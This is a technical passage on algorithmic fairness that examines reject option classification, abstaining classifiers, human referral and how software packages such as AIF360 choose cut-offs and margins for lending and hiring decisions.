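A bank could try to avoid that problem by using a fairness criterion to set the cut-offs. Blum and Stangl examine when this works, using a simplified world in which every applicant is on either the good or the bad side of a line. Suppose 90% of people on the good side would repay, compared with 10% on the bad side, and the share of applicants on the good side is the same in both groups. Now suppose half of the disadvantaged group's borrowers who would repay are mislabelled as defaulters. Only 45% of that group's applicants on the good side then appear to repay, so a classifier that minimises errors on these records refuses the entire group.

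Equal opportunity prevents this because a classifier that refused every disadvantaged applicant would have to refuse every advantaged applicant too, which would cause far more errors if the advantaged group is large enough. Blum and Stangl prove that, in that case, the most accurate classifier satisfying equal opportunity on the biased records is also the most accurate on the correct ones. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of applicants, this holds for any rate of mislabelling below 100%, provided that fewer than a third of people (10% in the example) have a different outcome from the one predicted for their side of the line.

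Reject option classification would also succeed in this example if the scores reflected group membership through other columns. Good-side applicants would score 0.45 in the disadvantaged group and 0.90 in the advantaged group. With θ = 0.6, the rule would approve those scoring 0.45 and keep the approval for those scoring 0.90. Both decisions would be right, and the selection-rate gap would be zero.

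Equal selection rates are a less reliable target when favourable cases are missing from the records. Blum and Stangl give an example in which half of each group is favourable and a perfect classifier exists, but half of the disadvantaged group's favourable cases never entered the data, so only a third of its remaining cases are favourable. On these records, the perfect classifier selects the two groups at different rates. A bank that widened the band until this gap closed would overcorrect, approving defaulters in the disadvantaged group or refusing good borrowers in the other. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that a correct classifier can show a gap after this kind of selection.

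Blum and Stangl also call equal selection rates inadequate when the only problem is mislabelling. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* is more favourable and gives exact conditions under which they restore the right decisions. For mislabelling alone, these reduce to

1 − 2δ > 2r(1−δ)ν,

where δ is the share of people who defy the prediction for their side of the line, r is the disadvantaged group's share of applicants, and ν is the rate of mislabelling. With δ = 0.1, r = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, the left side is 0.8 and the right side 0.18, so equal selection rates work comfortably.

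These results assume that the two groups have the same true base rates. Blum and Stangl accept that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Where the true rates differ, Hardt and colleagues' objection to equal selection rates still applies.

The simplified world also has nobody near the cut-off, since everyone's true probability is either 0.9 or 0.1. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* extends the equal-opportunity result to any spread of probabilities, under similar conditions. However, it guarantees the right decisions only for people outside the zone where an ordinary reject option would withhold a decision. Reject option classification changes decisions only inside that zone, so the guarantee does not cover them.

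### Testing on less biased outcomes

Kamiran and colleagues looked for evidence in the Dutch census, training classifiers on data from 1971 and testing them on data from 2001. In 1971, the gap between the shares of men and women in the favourable class for economic status was 58.66 percentage points. The gap was much smaller in 2001, although the paper gives it as 28.23 points in one place and 24.23 in another. To make the two censuses comparable, the researchers changed the target for 2001 and removed columns such as occupation.

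Accuracy generally fell as θ increased in the other tests, but in this test it rose until the classifiers' gap had narrowed to about 20 points, then started to fall. Kamiran and colleagues attribute the fall to discrimination that remained in the 2001 data, and expect accuracy to keep rising on data without discrimination.

The test shows that a change that lowers measured accuracy on old records can improve predictions of newer outcomes. It is much weaker evidence about discrimination, because the 2001 census reflects thirty years of social and economic change and so isn't a corrected version of the 1971 one. Accuracy peaked when the gap between men and women in the classifiers' predictions roughly matched the gap in the test data. One would expect this whether the 1971 gap came from biased decisions or from other differences between men's and women's working lives. The experiment also didn't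 compare relabelling near the cut-off with relabelling elsewhere, so it can't show where bias acted.

A better test would use two sets of labels for the same people. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) do this in *ABCFair* with 856 school students, using the students' actual results and other people's guesses about those results. They train on the guesses, which they assume to be far more biased, and test on the results. On these data, accuracy rose with fairness. The ten methods they tested did not include reject option classification, though one sets a separate cut-off for each group. They warn that such datasets are rare and often small.

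### Near-ties in merit

The remaining argument is that when two applicants are practically tied, neither has a stronger claim to the loan, so the bank arguably wrongs nobody by letting group membership decide. Employers who treat close test scores as equal rely on similar reasoning.

Whether the people in the band are tied depends on its width. They are nearly tied if the bank approves a disadvantaged applicant at 0.49 and refuses an advantaged one at 0.51. If the scores are calibrated and the two outcomes are independent, there is a 26% chance that only the refused applicant would have repaid and a 24% chance that only the approved one would. With θ = 0.7, the bank can approve someone at 0.32 and refuse someone at 0.66, as in the ten-person example. The chance that only the refused applicant would have repaid is then 45%, against 11% for only the approved one.

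Equal scores don't guarantee equal merit either. One applicant may score 0.5 because the bank has records of 1,000 very similar borrowers, half of whom repaid. Another may score 0.5 because the bank has records of only ten such borrowers, five of whom repaid. The true repayment rate is probably within about 3 points of 50% in the first case, but could easily be 25% or 75% in the second. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it would remain however much data they had, and epistemic if it comes from scarce data or a poor model. More records, or information the bank left out, such as rent payments, might show that the second applicant is very likely to repay.

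Despite this distinction, reversing either decision adds no errors on average, as long as the scores are calibrated. But only the first applicant's score reflects a well-established probability. The second applicant's score of 0.5 may just mean that the bank knows too little, and the obvious remedy is to find out more before deciding. Kamiran and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that the boundary a classifier learns can be "quite arbitrary" where there are few training examples, which makes distance from it a poor measure of risk, and they suggest more human oversight.

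Scarce data can also make individual decisions unstable. If the bank retrained its classifier on a different sample of past borrowers, an applicant's score might fall from 0.51 to 0.48, and they would lose the loan even though nothing about them had changed. An advantaged applicant refused under the rule therefore has a weaker complaint, since the original approval was partly luck, but this doesn't explain why a disadvantaged applicant should get the loan instead. A lottery among everyone in the band would break the tie just as fairly. To prefer relabelling by group, the bank has to make the value judgement that narrowing the gap is worthwhile in itself, or believe, based on evidence of bias, that the disadvantaged group's scores are too low.

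The bank could instead pass uncertain cases to a loan officer. However, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) cites work by Jones and colleagues showing that withholding decisions can harm some demographic groups even when it improves overall accuracy. A bank that chooses human review would still need to check the results for each group.

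## Other ways to find uncertain cases

A score near the cut-off is only one sign that a decision is doubtful. Kamiran and colleagues propose one variant of their rule that uses disagreement among several classifiers and another that uses past outcomes for similar people in the other group. Both variants still automate every decision, whereas other researchers have designed systems that pass doubtful cases to a person.

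### Disagreement between classifiers

Ensemble rejection replaces the score with a vote. Suppose a bank has K classifiers and K⁺ of them would approve an applicant. The bank decides by group if

max[K⁺/K, 1 − K⁺/K] ≤ θ,

and otherwise follows the majority. Because only the votes count, the method also works with classifiers that don't produce probabilities.

With five classifiers, the larger side of the vote has three, four or five members, or a share of 0.6, 0.8 or 1. So only a few settings of θ give different results.

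| θ | Votes decided by group | Approvals a disadvantaged applicant needs | Approvals an advantaged applicant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | none | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 to just below 0.8 | 3–2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 to just below 1 | 3–2 and 4–1 | 1 | 5 |

With θ = 0.6, an applicant approved by three of the five classifiers gets the loan only if they are in the disadvantaged group.

Votes and average scores can identify different cases as uncertain. If all five classifiers score an applicant at 0.51, the vote is unanimous and the approval stands, although every score is barely above the 0.5 cut-off. If four score an advantaged applicant at 0.95 and one at 0.45, the average is 0.85, which is outside the band at θ = 0.8. But the vote is 4–1, so ensemble rejection with the same θ refuses the loan because one score is just below the cut-off.

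The bank can also set θ just below 1, so that every split vote counts as doubtful, and control the selection-rate gap by choosing which classifiers to use. Kamiran and colleagues define the disagreement of a set of classifiers as the share of people on whom at least two of them differ. If the classifiers split on 120 of 1,000 applicants, disagreement is 12%.

On the American crime data, logistic regression and a decision tree disagreed on 11.53% of cases. Naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, disagreed on 36.55%, and using this pair brought the gap between groups to zero. Adding classifiers also raised disagreement. On the Dutch census of 2001, it rose from 5.91% with two classifiers to 12.05% with five, and on Adult it rose from 6.62% with two to 9.50% with four. On all three datasets, the gap fell as disagreement rose, and accuracy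 generally fell too.

When the classifiers disagree, applicants from the disadvantaged group are approved and those from the advantaged group are rejected. This narrows the gap almost automatically, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the classifiers identified the right cases as uncertain. A bank could increase disagreement by adding a classifier that approves applicants at random, which would split the vote on about half of the cases where the others agree. The gap would shrink, but many of the reversed decisions would be ones on which the original classifiers agreed.

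Kamiran and colleagues treat the classifiers as a panel of experts with different biases. But classifiers trained on the same biased records may all learn the same bias and therefore agree.

### Comparison with similar people in the other group

Situational rejection adds a check to either of the previous methods. For each doubtful case, it finds the k most similar people in the other group and assigns the label that most of them have.

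Suppose an employer has records of whom it hired in the past. A woman with 6 years of experience and 70 points on a test gets a score of 0.46. With θ = 0.6, the plain rule would hire her. Situational rejection compares her with the most similar men, here treating five test points as equal to one year of experience.

| Man | Experience (years) | Test points | Distance from her | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
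| A | 6 | 72 | 0.4 | yes |
| B | 7 | 70 | 1.0 | yes |
| C | 5 | 74 | 1.8 | no |
| D | 8 | 69 | 2.2 | no |
| E | 4 | 65 | 3.0 | no |

With k = 3, two of the three nearest men were hired, so she gets the job, but with k = 5, only two of the five were, so she doesn't. The employer has to choose k and the measure of distance, and either choice can change the decision.

Kamiran and colleagues want to relabel only people who were treated differently from their peers, and they expect to need a wider band to reduce the gap by the same amount. Taken literally, their rule can also reject a woman at 0.54 whom the classifier would have hired, if the employer turned down most similar men. Widening the band can therefore now increase the gap.

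The method imitates situation testing, a procedure from discrimination law in which two applicants with similar qualifications but, for example, different races apply for the same job or service. A difference in outcome is evidence of discrimination. The computer version uses existing records instead of arranged pairs, so the men in the table resemble the woman only in the recorded columns and may have applied in a different year or for a different job. The analogy is even weaker for a bank whose labels record repayment, because the neighbours' labels then show whether those people repaid, not how the bank treated them.

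Kamiran and colleagues say that situational rejection can help to establish discrimination in court. They rate the method's "legal authenticity" as high and that of their other two methods as medium. These are their opinions, because their experiments measured accuracy, gaps and running times and did not test how a judge would view a list of nearest neighbours.

In those experiments, situational rejection and the plain rule achieved similar accuracy at similar gaps. The running times, in seconds, differed more.

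| | Crime data | Dutch census | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule, logistic regression | 0.58 | 7.86 | 14.23 |
| Ensemble rejection, logistic regression and decision tree | 0.76 | 9.33 | 18.54 |
| Situational rejection, logistic regression | 3.2 | 78 | 54.55 |

Searching for neighbours made situational rejection about four to ten times slower than the plain rule. The extra time would rarely matter to a lender, and the search provides a reason for each decision that a person can inspect.

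### How withholding decisions can widen gaps

An ordinary reject option withholds doubtful decisions regardless of group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested it on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. As the classifiers withheld more decisions, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on every dataset, but some groups gained much less than others.

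On the MultiNLI dataset, where the task is to tell if one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the decisions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% in the next lowest. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour from photos, accuracy fell in the group with the lowest accuracy.

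Suppose, for example, that two groups have 100 people each, and that a classifier is right about half the time in both groups when its score is near the cut-off.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Withheld | 10 correct, 10 wrong | 20 correct, 20 wrong |
| Correct among the rest | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Removing cases that the classifier gets right half the time raises accuracy in a group whose accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it in a group whose accuracy starts below 50%. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions.

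The danger is greatest when a classifier is confident but wrong. One of the tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with chest tubes, so a classifier can learn to look for the tubes and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. Those patients may be the ones nobody has treated yet, and no doctor reviews their X-rays if the classifier is confident in its wrong answer.

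When Jones and colleagues instead trained classifiers to do as well as possible on the group with the worst results, withholding decisions improved accuracy in every group. This training requires group labels, which a lender may not have.

*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods that use uncertainty, found that withholding decisions in uncertain cases reduced errors but didn't make predictions more balanced between groups. On five of the six fairness measures reported, the best results came from methods that decided every case.

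### Controlling who gets referred

*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) builds fairness into the choice of which cases to withhold from automatic decision. The bank fixes the share of each group that it will decide automatically, for example 90%. The paper's rule makes the fewest errors on the cases it decides, among all rules that meet those shares and give the groups equal selection rates in the automatic decisions.

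The best rule has a separate cut-off for each group, and a separate zone in which decisions are withheld. The position of each zone depends only on the fairness requirement, but the width also depends on how many cases the bank is willing to refer. Like reject option classification, the method is post-processing and uses group membership. The bank can set the zones using data on new applicants whose outcomes are still unknown, because neither the referral rates nor the selection rates depend on who repays.

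Schreuder and Chzhen prove that both requirements will hold approximately for any initial classifier, given enough such applicants. With two groups and 10,000 applicants from each, their result implies that the share decided automatically will be within about 2.4 points of its target, with 95% probability. The guarantee for selection rates is much looser. If the bank decides 90% of cases automatically, the guarantee only limits the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate to about 30 points. Reducing that limit to 3 points takes about a million applicants per group.

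The method did far better than this in experiments on Adult and German Credit that referred between 1% and 20% of each group. On Adult, it largely equalised selection rates, and its accuracy matched the original classifier's at a fairly low referral rate. On German Credit, referring 1% was enough, although the results varied more on this small dataset, whose sex column is unreliable. But the accuracy comparison favours the method, because its accuracy is measured only on the cases it did not refer, while the original classifier's is measured on all cases.

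A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave many people the same score, so the method missed its referral targets on the Adult dataset. Adding a random number of at most 0.001 to each score fixed this, but it also means that tied applicants are chosen for human review at random.

Equal selection rates in the automatic decisions do not guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose the bank refers 10% of each group to its loan officers, who approve 70% of the advantaged applicants they see and 30% of the disadvantaged ones. The gap in overall approval rates is then 0.10 × 40 = 4 percentage points. If the bank refers 20%, the gap is 8 points. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their approach assumes accurate and fair reviewers.

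Another way is to account for the reviewer's weaknesses. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed a system that learns when to defer to a particular decision maker, with a penalty for unequal error rates between groups. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that medical imaging benchmarks still test either fairness or cooperation with people, but not both.

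### Referring predictions that look unfair

Searching only for uncertain cases will miss predictions that are confident but unfair. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* presents a system called IFAC that checks for both uncertainty and unfairness. It first looks for subgroups, such as women of a certain age in a certain occupation, that receive the unfavourable prediction unusually often. For a person in one of these subgroups, it then runs a form of situation testing, which compares similar people from a reference group, such as white men, with similar people outside it, and the results determine what happens to the prediction.

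| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the fairness checks | keep | refer to a person |
| Fails the fairness checks | refer to a person | reverse |

In one example, the classifier gives a woman in her sixties who works in sales a 74.17% probability of a low income. Among people of her age in sales, it predicted a low income for 90% of women but only 40% of others. Two thirds of the most similar white men had a high income, compared with none of the most similar people outside that group. The prediction fails both checks, but the classifier is confident enough that IFAC refers the prediction instead of changing it. If the classifier had been less confident, IFAC would have changed the prediction to a high income, on the assumption that unfair and uncertain predictions are probably wrong.

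The researchers tested the system on American census data with 20% of cases referred. The last column below shows how much six groups, defined by sex and race, differed in the share of high earners wrongly predicted to have a low income.

| Random forest | Accuracy on decided cases | Difference between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Decides everyone | 78% | 27 points |
| Withholds uncertain cases | 83% | 40 points |
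| IFAC | 80% | 20 points |

IFAC was three percentage points less accurate than ordinary withholding but halved the difference between groups. Part of this reduction came from a higher error rate for white men, which rose from 33% with no withholding to 37%, while the rate for white women fell from 57% to 44%. On court records from Wisconsin the benefits were smaller, and with one of the three classifiers IFAC narrowed the differences no more than ordinary withholding did.

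*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that withholding decisions based on confidence harms small subgroups most. Its method withholds a prediction only if the data contain enough evidence to reject both the favourable and the unfavourable prediction, so a shortage of records is not a reason to withhold.

### What human review adds

A reviewer can obtain information that the classifier lacked, for instance by ordering another medical test, and can judge whether a comparison makes sense. IFAC flagged low-income predictions for two black women in management because most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep her prediction. The men compared with the second woman matched her on both, so a reviewer might overrule hers. These cases are illustrations, and the researchers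 leave the question of how reviewers would use such explanations to future studies.

Evidence from real decision makers is less encouraging. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system was designed to be fair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Angelova and colleagues in which most human overrides either were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups. A minority of decision makers outperformed the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

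The way cases are selected can make reviewers less accurate. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three referral methods on chest X-rays in which only about 3% of the training cases showed a collapsed lung. With 10% of all cases referred, the methods passed on between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs, so reviewers would see a much higher share of collapsed lungs than the full data contains.

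Pesenti and colleagues tested how people handle a lopsided mix of cases by having 226 participants sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the pictures, but only 62% when they made up 90%. Recognition of non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were in the majority. After a long run of identical answers, participants in the lopsided conditions were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. Galaxy pictures are very different from loan applications, but the researchers' suggested remedy, telling reviewers that the cases may be mostly of one kind, is easy to apply.

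Referral also treats applicants differently before anyone decides their case. Sparse or patchy credit records make scores less certain, so people from under-represented groups may go to manual review more often, where they wait longer and their result depends on which loan officer they get. The officer can't predict the outcome any better than the classifier can. For these reasons, Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones with a warning. They acknowledge that officers might treat the flag as a reason to refuse, and that its effect on the quality of decisions is still uncertain.

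## Choosing the cut-off and the width of the band

A bank that uses the relabelling rule for doubtful cases must set two numbers, the cut-off and the margin. Kamiran and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 0.5 and left the margin to the user. Software can now search for both, but the bank must first decide which gap between groups to narrow, how large a gap to accept and what counts as good performance.

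### Which gap, and between which groups

Besides equal selection rates and equal error rates, a bank may care about sufficiency. Sufficiency requires that people who get the same decision turn out equally well in both groups, so that approved borrowers, for instance, repay equally often. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that a single cut-off for everyone usually achieves neither equal selection rates nor equal error rates. Reject option classification can aim for either, but this often makes sufficiency worse. If a bank approves disadvantaged applicants with scores from 0.40 and advantaged ones only from 0.60, the disadvantaged borrowers it approves will usually default more often than the advantaged ones.

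The fairness measure also affects where the cut-offs should be. For equal selection rates, the best shift depends on each group's size. According to *FairRR*, the best shift for equal opportunity depends on how many people in each group would repay, and the best shift for equal false positive rates depends on how many would default. Approving one more good borrower raises the true positive rate by 5 percentage points in a group with 20 good borrowers, but by half a point in a group with 200.

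AIF360 can limit the selection-rate gap, the gap in true positive rates, or the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so it is zero if the disadvantaged group is 10 points lower on one rate and 10 points higher on the other. MathWorks' *fairnessThresholder*, which implements the method in MATLAB, averages the absolute gaps instead.

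The result also depends on which group the software treats as disadvantaged. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to predict at enrolment who would complete their programme. They applied the rule with θ = 0.6, and their code treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. This was international students, but the classifier already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. The rule changed these rates to 92.1% and 71.3%, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to 21. When they instead identified the disadvantaged group from the observed rates, the rule narrowed the gap.

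The same experiment shows why choosing the favourable outcome needs equal care. The college's advisers contact students whom the classifier expects to fail, so a prediction of success can deprive a struggling student of help. The test data included 42 students of unknown gender, the smallest gender group. The rule raised the number of these students predicted to succeed from 19 to 23. The published error rates imply that only one of the four extra students succeeded, and that the other three lost their place on an adviser's list.

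### How much of a gap to accept

Yeh and colleagues (2024) describe two common ways to measure a gap between groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's or dividing the smaller rate by the larger. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

| Advantaged group's selection rate | Disadvantaged group's selection rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4 points | 0.60 |
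| 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.83 |

By default, AIF360 allows a difference of up to 5 points in either direction, so it accepts the first row and rejects the second. *fairmodels* and MathWorks by default require a ratio of at least 0.8, so they reject the first row and accept the second. The R package *fairmodels* takes this limit from the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on hiring, and also applies it to other measures, such as true positive rates. A ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. In the first row, the refusal rates are 90% and 94%, and their ratio is 0.96, well above the 0.8 limit.

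Removing the last few points of a gap between groups lowers accuracy the most. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, measured this on the Adult dataset with a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group. Accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.5% when they reduced the tolerated gap from 14 points to 10, and twice as much, from 79.7% to 79.1%, when they reduced it from 4 points to zero. Each further reduction changes decisions further from the cut-off, where the classifier is more often right.

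A bank can learn more by drawing up the same list from its own records and picking a point on it than by accepting a default, but the choice is still a judgement. The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* calls the width of the band subjective and warns that a wide band may affect a large share of decisions.

### What to maximise

AIF360 picks the pair with the best balanced accuracy. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose a share π of N applicants would repay. Approving one with score p adds p/(πN) to the expected true positive rate and (1−p)/((1−π)N) to the expected false positive rate. Balanced accuracy rises only if the first amount is larger, and

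p/π > (1−p)/(1−π)

simplifies to p > π. If the scores are calibrated, the best cut-off for balanced accuracy is therefore the share of people in the favourable class. A demonstration that accompanies AIF360 bears this out. Without any fairness limit, the best cut-offs were 0.27 on Adult, 0.67 on German Credit and 0.51 on COMPAS, where the favourable classes make up about 25%, 70% and 55% of people.

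Maximising balanced accuracy thus fixes the relative cost of the two errors regardless of the lender's actual losses. On German Credit, it treats a loan to a defaulter as 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, times as costly as turning away a good borrower. The prime lender described earlier, for whom the ratio is 4.6, would do better to minimise its total losses. MathWorks lets users do this by supplying their own cost matrix or loss function.

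Plain accuracy is a poor basis for choosing the cut-off when one class is rare. *PAR* (2026) uses the credit dataset GMSC, on which a neural network's acceptance scores average well below 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 would refuse almost everyone, and a band from 0.4 to 0.6 would contain hardly anyone. The researchers instead chose the cut-off with the largest difference between true and false positive rates, which is the same as maximising balanced accuracy. This cut-off averaged 0.06.

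### Three sets of records

The bank needs one set of records to train the classifier, a second to choose the cut-off and margin, and a third to test the result. If it chose the cut-off and margin on the training records, too few people would appear to be near the cut-off, because classifiers tend to be overconfident about cases they were trained on. McConvey and colleagues used half of their records for training and a quarter for each of the other steps. The AIF360 demonstration uses 70%, 15% and 15%.

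The bank needs the third set, the test records, because the search compares thousands of pairs of cut-off and margin and keeps the one that does best on the validation records. That pair probably did well there partly by luck, so its validation results are likely to be better than its results on new records. If the bank adjusts the margin after seeing the test results, the test records become a second validation set, and the bank needs new records for testing.

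### The search in AIF360

The code of AIF360 version 0.2.3 describes the following procedure:

1. Take 100 evenly spaced cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99.
2. For each cut-off c, take 50 evenly spaced margins m, from 0 to the smaller of c and 1−c.
3. Apply the relabelling rule to the validation records with each of these 5,000 pairs, and calculate the balanced accuracy and the gap.
4. Discard the pairs whose gap is outside ±0.05, and keep the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

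Since the rule is equivalent to two group-specific cut-offs, c−m and c+m, the search is really a search over those. It covers every combination that favours the disadvantaged group. Let d be the cut-off wanted for that group and a the higher one wanted for the advantaged group. Then

c = (a+d)/2 and m = (a−d)/2

produce exactly this combination. The margin must not exceed c or 1−c. The first condition reduces to d ≥ 0 and the second to a ≤ 1, so both always hold. For cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.55, the bank needs c = 0.425 and m = 0.125. The nearest pair on the grid gives about 0.304 and 0.547. In general, the grid gets within about 0.01 of any combination.

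The search also covers useless combinations of cut-off and band width. If the cut-off is so high that nobody gets a loan, the selection-rate gap is zero and the pair qualifies, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. If the selected pair has a balanced accuracy close to 50%, the search has failed, even though the software reports no problem.

Sometimes no pair of cut-off and margin keeps the gap within the tolerated range. This can happen if every score is either 0.001 or 0.999. Small margins then change nothing, while the largest reverse the decisions for a whole class of people, so the gap can jump from far below the range to far above it. When no pair qualifies, AIF360 version 0.2.3 issues a warning and returns the pair with the lowest signed gap. The gap is the disadvantaged group's rate minus the advantaged group's, so this pair is the worst one for the disadvantaged group. If the gaps were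 −0.12, −0.08 and 0.06, the code would choose −0.12.

Safety CLI's *Aif360*, a page from a company that tracks software packages, lists version 0.6.1, from April 2024, as the latest release. The current AIF360 documentation gives the same settings and defaults as version 0.2.3 but does not cover what happens when no pair qualifies. A user can find out by running the search with an impossible requirement, such as a gap between 2 and 3, and checking which pair it returns. Until the user has done this, it is safest to treat the warning as an error and discard the result.

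AIF360 has a second version of the method that works with the Python library scikit-learn. In this version, the cut-off is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1 by default, but the user can change them or run a separate search for other values. The example search in the documentation excludes any pair of cut-off and margin that leaves the disadvantaged group more than 10 points behind, but it doesn't limit how far ahead that group can end up. A user who copies this example could end up with a large gap in favour of the disadvantaged group.

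### How other software differs

Holistic AI's source code for reject option classification uses the same grid and tolerance as AIF360. But if no pair qualifies, it chooses the pair with the gap closest to zero, which is presumably what most users would expect.

In the R package *fairmodels*, the user picks the cut-off and the margin, as the package does not search for them. The user can then check whether five fairness measures are within the four-fifths limits. A separate function varies the cut-off for one group and finds the value with the smallest disparity, without taking accuracy into account.

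The MATLAB function searches for the width of the band but keeps it centred on the classifier's normal cut-off. By default, it minimises the share of wrong decisions. An empty result can mean either that the function found no suitable width or that the original decisions already met the requirement. The function also defaults to taking the largest group as the reference group, whose members get the unfavourable outcome inside the band. The same assumption misdirected the correction at the Ontario college.

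| | AIF360 0.2.3 | Holistic AI | *fairmodels* | MathWorks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for | cut-off and margin | cut-off and margin | nothing | margin |
| Maximises | balanced accuracy | balanced accuracy | nothing | accuracy, or a measure the user chooses |
| Default tolerance | difference within ±0.05 | difference within ±0.05 | ratio from 0.8 to 1.25, as a check | ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 |
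| If nothing qualifies | lowest signed gap | gap closest to zero | does not apply | no result |

In MathWorks' example on the Adult dataset, women's selection rate rose from 74% of men's to 100%, while the error rate fell slightly, from 20.8% to 20.6%. The error rate probably fell because the training evens out the two classes, which makes the classifier predict high incomes too often. Reversing some of those predictions for men therefore corrects errors.

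### Why equal margins are wasteful

The earlier example of 800 advantaged and 200 disadvantaged applicants showed that equal margins can cause more errors than necessary. A short calculation gives the pair of cut-offs that balances favourable outcomes with the fewest errors.

Suppose the scores are calibrated, the disadvantaged group has n_d members and a cut-off of t_d, and the advantaged group has n_a members and a cut-off of t_a. Approving one more disadvantaged applicant, whose score is just below t_d, adds 1−2t_d expected errors and narrows the selection-rate gap by 1/n_d, which is n_d(1−2t_d) expected errors per unit of narrowing. Refusing one more advantaged applicant, whose score is just above t_a, adds 2t_a−1 expected errors and narrows the gap by 1/n_a, which is n_a(2t_a−1) expected errors per unit.

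If one of these costs were lower, the bank could save errors by moving that group's cut-off a little further and the other one a little less. At the cheapest pair, the two must be equal:

n_d(1−2t_d) = n_a(2t_a−1).

This is the inverse proportion to group size described earlier, which *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) also derives.

Suppose the bank in that example now wants to close a 20-point gap. As before, each 0.1-wide range of scores contains 10% of each group.

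| Disadvantaged margin | Advantaged margin | Approvals added | Approvals withdrawn | Expected extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 160 | 32 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.16 | 0.04 | 32 | 32 | 6.4 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 8 |

With equal margins, the 20 added approvals and 80 withdrawn ones add an average of 0.10 errors per changed decision, or 10 in total. Cut-offs of 0.34 and 0.54 add the fewest errors, 6.4. They satisfy the condition, since 200 × 0.32 and 800 × 0.08 are both 64. They also leave the total number of loans unchanged, while equal margins reduce it by 60. Even lowering only the disadvantaged group's cut-off, so that nobody loses a loan, adds fewer errors than equal margins do.

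The MATLAB function cannot find the cheapest pair because it keeps the band centred. AIF360's grid includes that pair as a cut-off of 0.44 with a margin of 0.10, but AIF360 may select another because it maximises balanced accuracy. A lender with different error costs should measure both margins from its break-even score. At a break-even score of 0.82, the same margins of 0.16 below and 0.04 above would give cut-offs of 0.66 and 0.86.

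### The AIF360 demonstration

The demonstration applies the search to logistic regression on three datasets. The results below show the selection-rate gap before and after, in percentage points, when that gap was the target. A negative gap means that the originally disadvantaged group now has the higher selection rate.

| | Cut-offs found (disadvantaged, advantaged) | Gap, validation data | Gap, test data | Balanced accuracy, test data |
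|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 0.32, 0.69 | 37.0 → 4.4 | 35.8 → 3.4 | 0.742 → 0.597 |
| Adult, by race | 0.42, 0.59 | 22.3 → 0.1 | 22.8 → −0.1 | 0.742 → 0.620 |
| COMPAS, by sex | 0.52, 0.65 | 28.0 → −2.3 | 27.2 → 3.1 | 0.677 → 0.675 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.52, 0.65 | 32.3 → 4.7 | 24.9 → −5.8 | 0.677 → 0.651 |
| German Credit, by age | 0.63, 0.78 | 25.3 → 3.3 | 32.3 → 10.4 | 0.652 → 0.632 |

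On COMPAS, the rule nearly removed a 27-point gap between the sexes with almost no loss of balanced accuracy. On German Credit, the search reduced the gap between age groups to 3 points on the validation data, but the gap was 10 points on the test data, twice the tolerated amount.

Balanced accuracy on Adult fell by 14.5 points when the groups were defined by sex, which is a suspiciously large drop. The best cut-off was 0.27 without a fairness limit. With the limit, the search returned 0.505, the lowest value on its grid above 0.5. The demonstration reports 18 searches, covering three datasets, two attributes and three fairness measures, and all of them returned a cut-off above 0.5.

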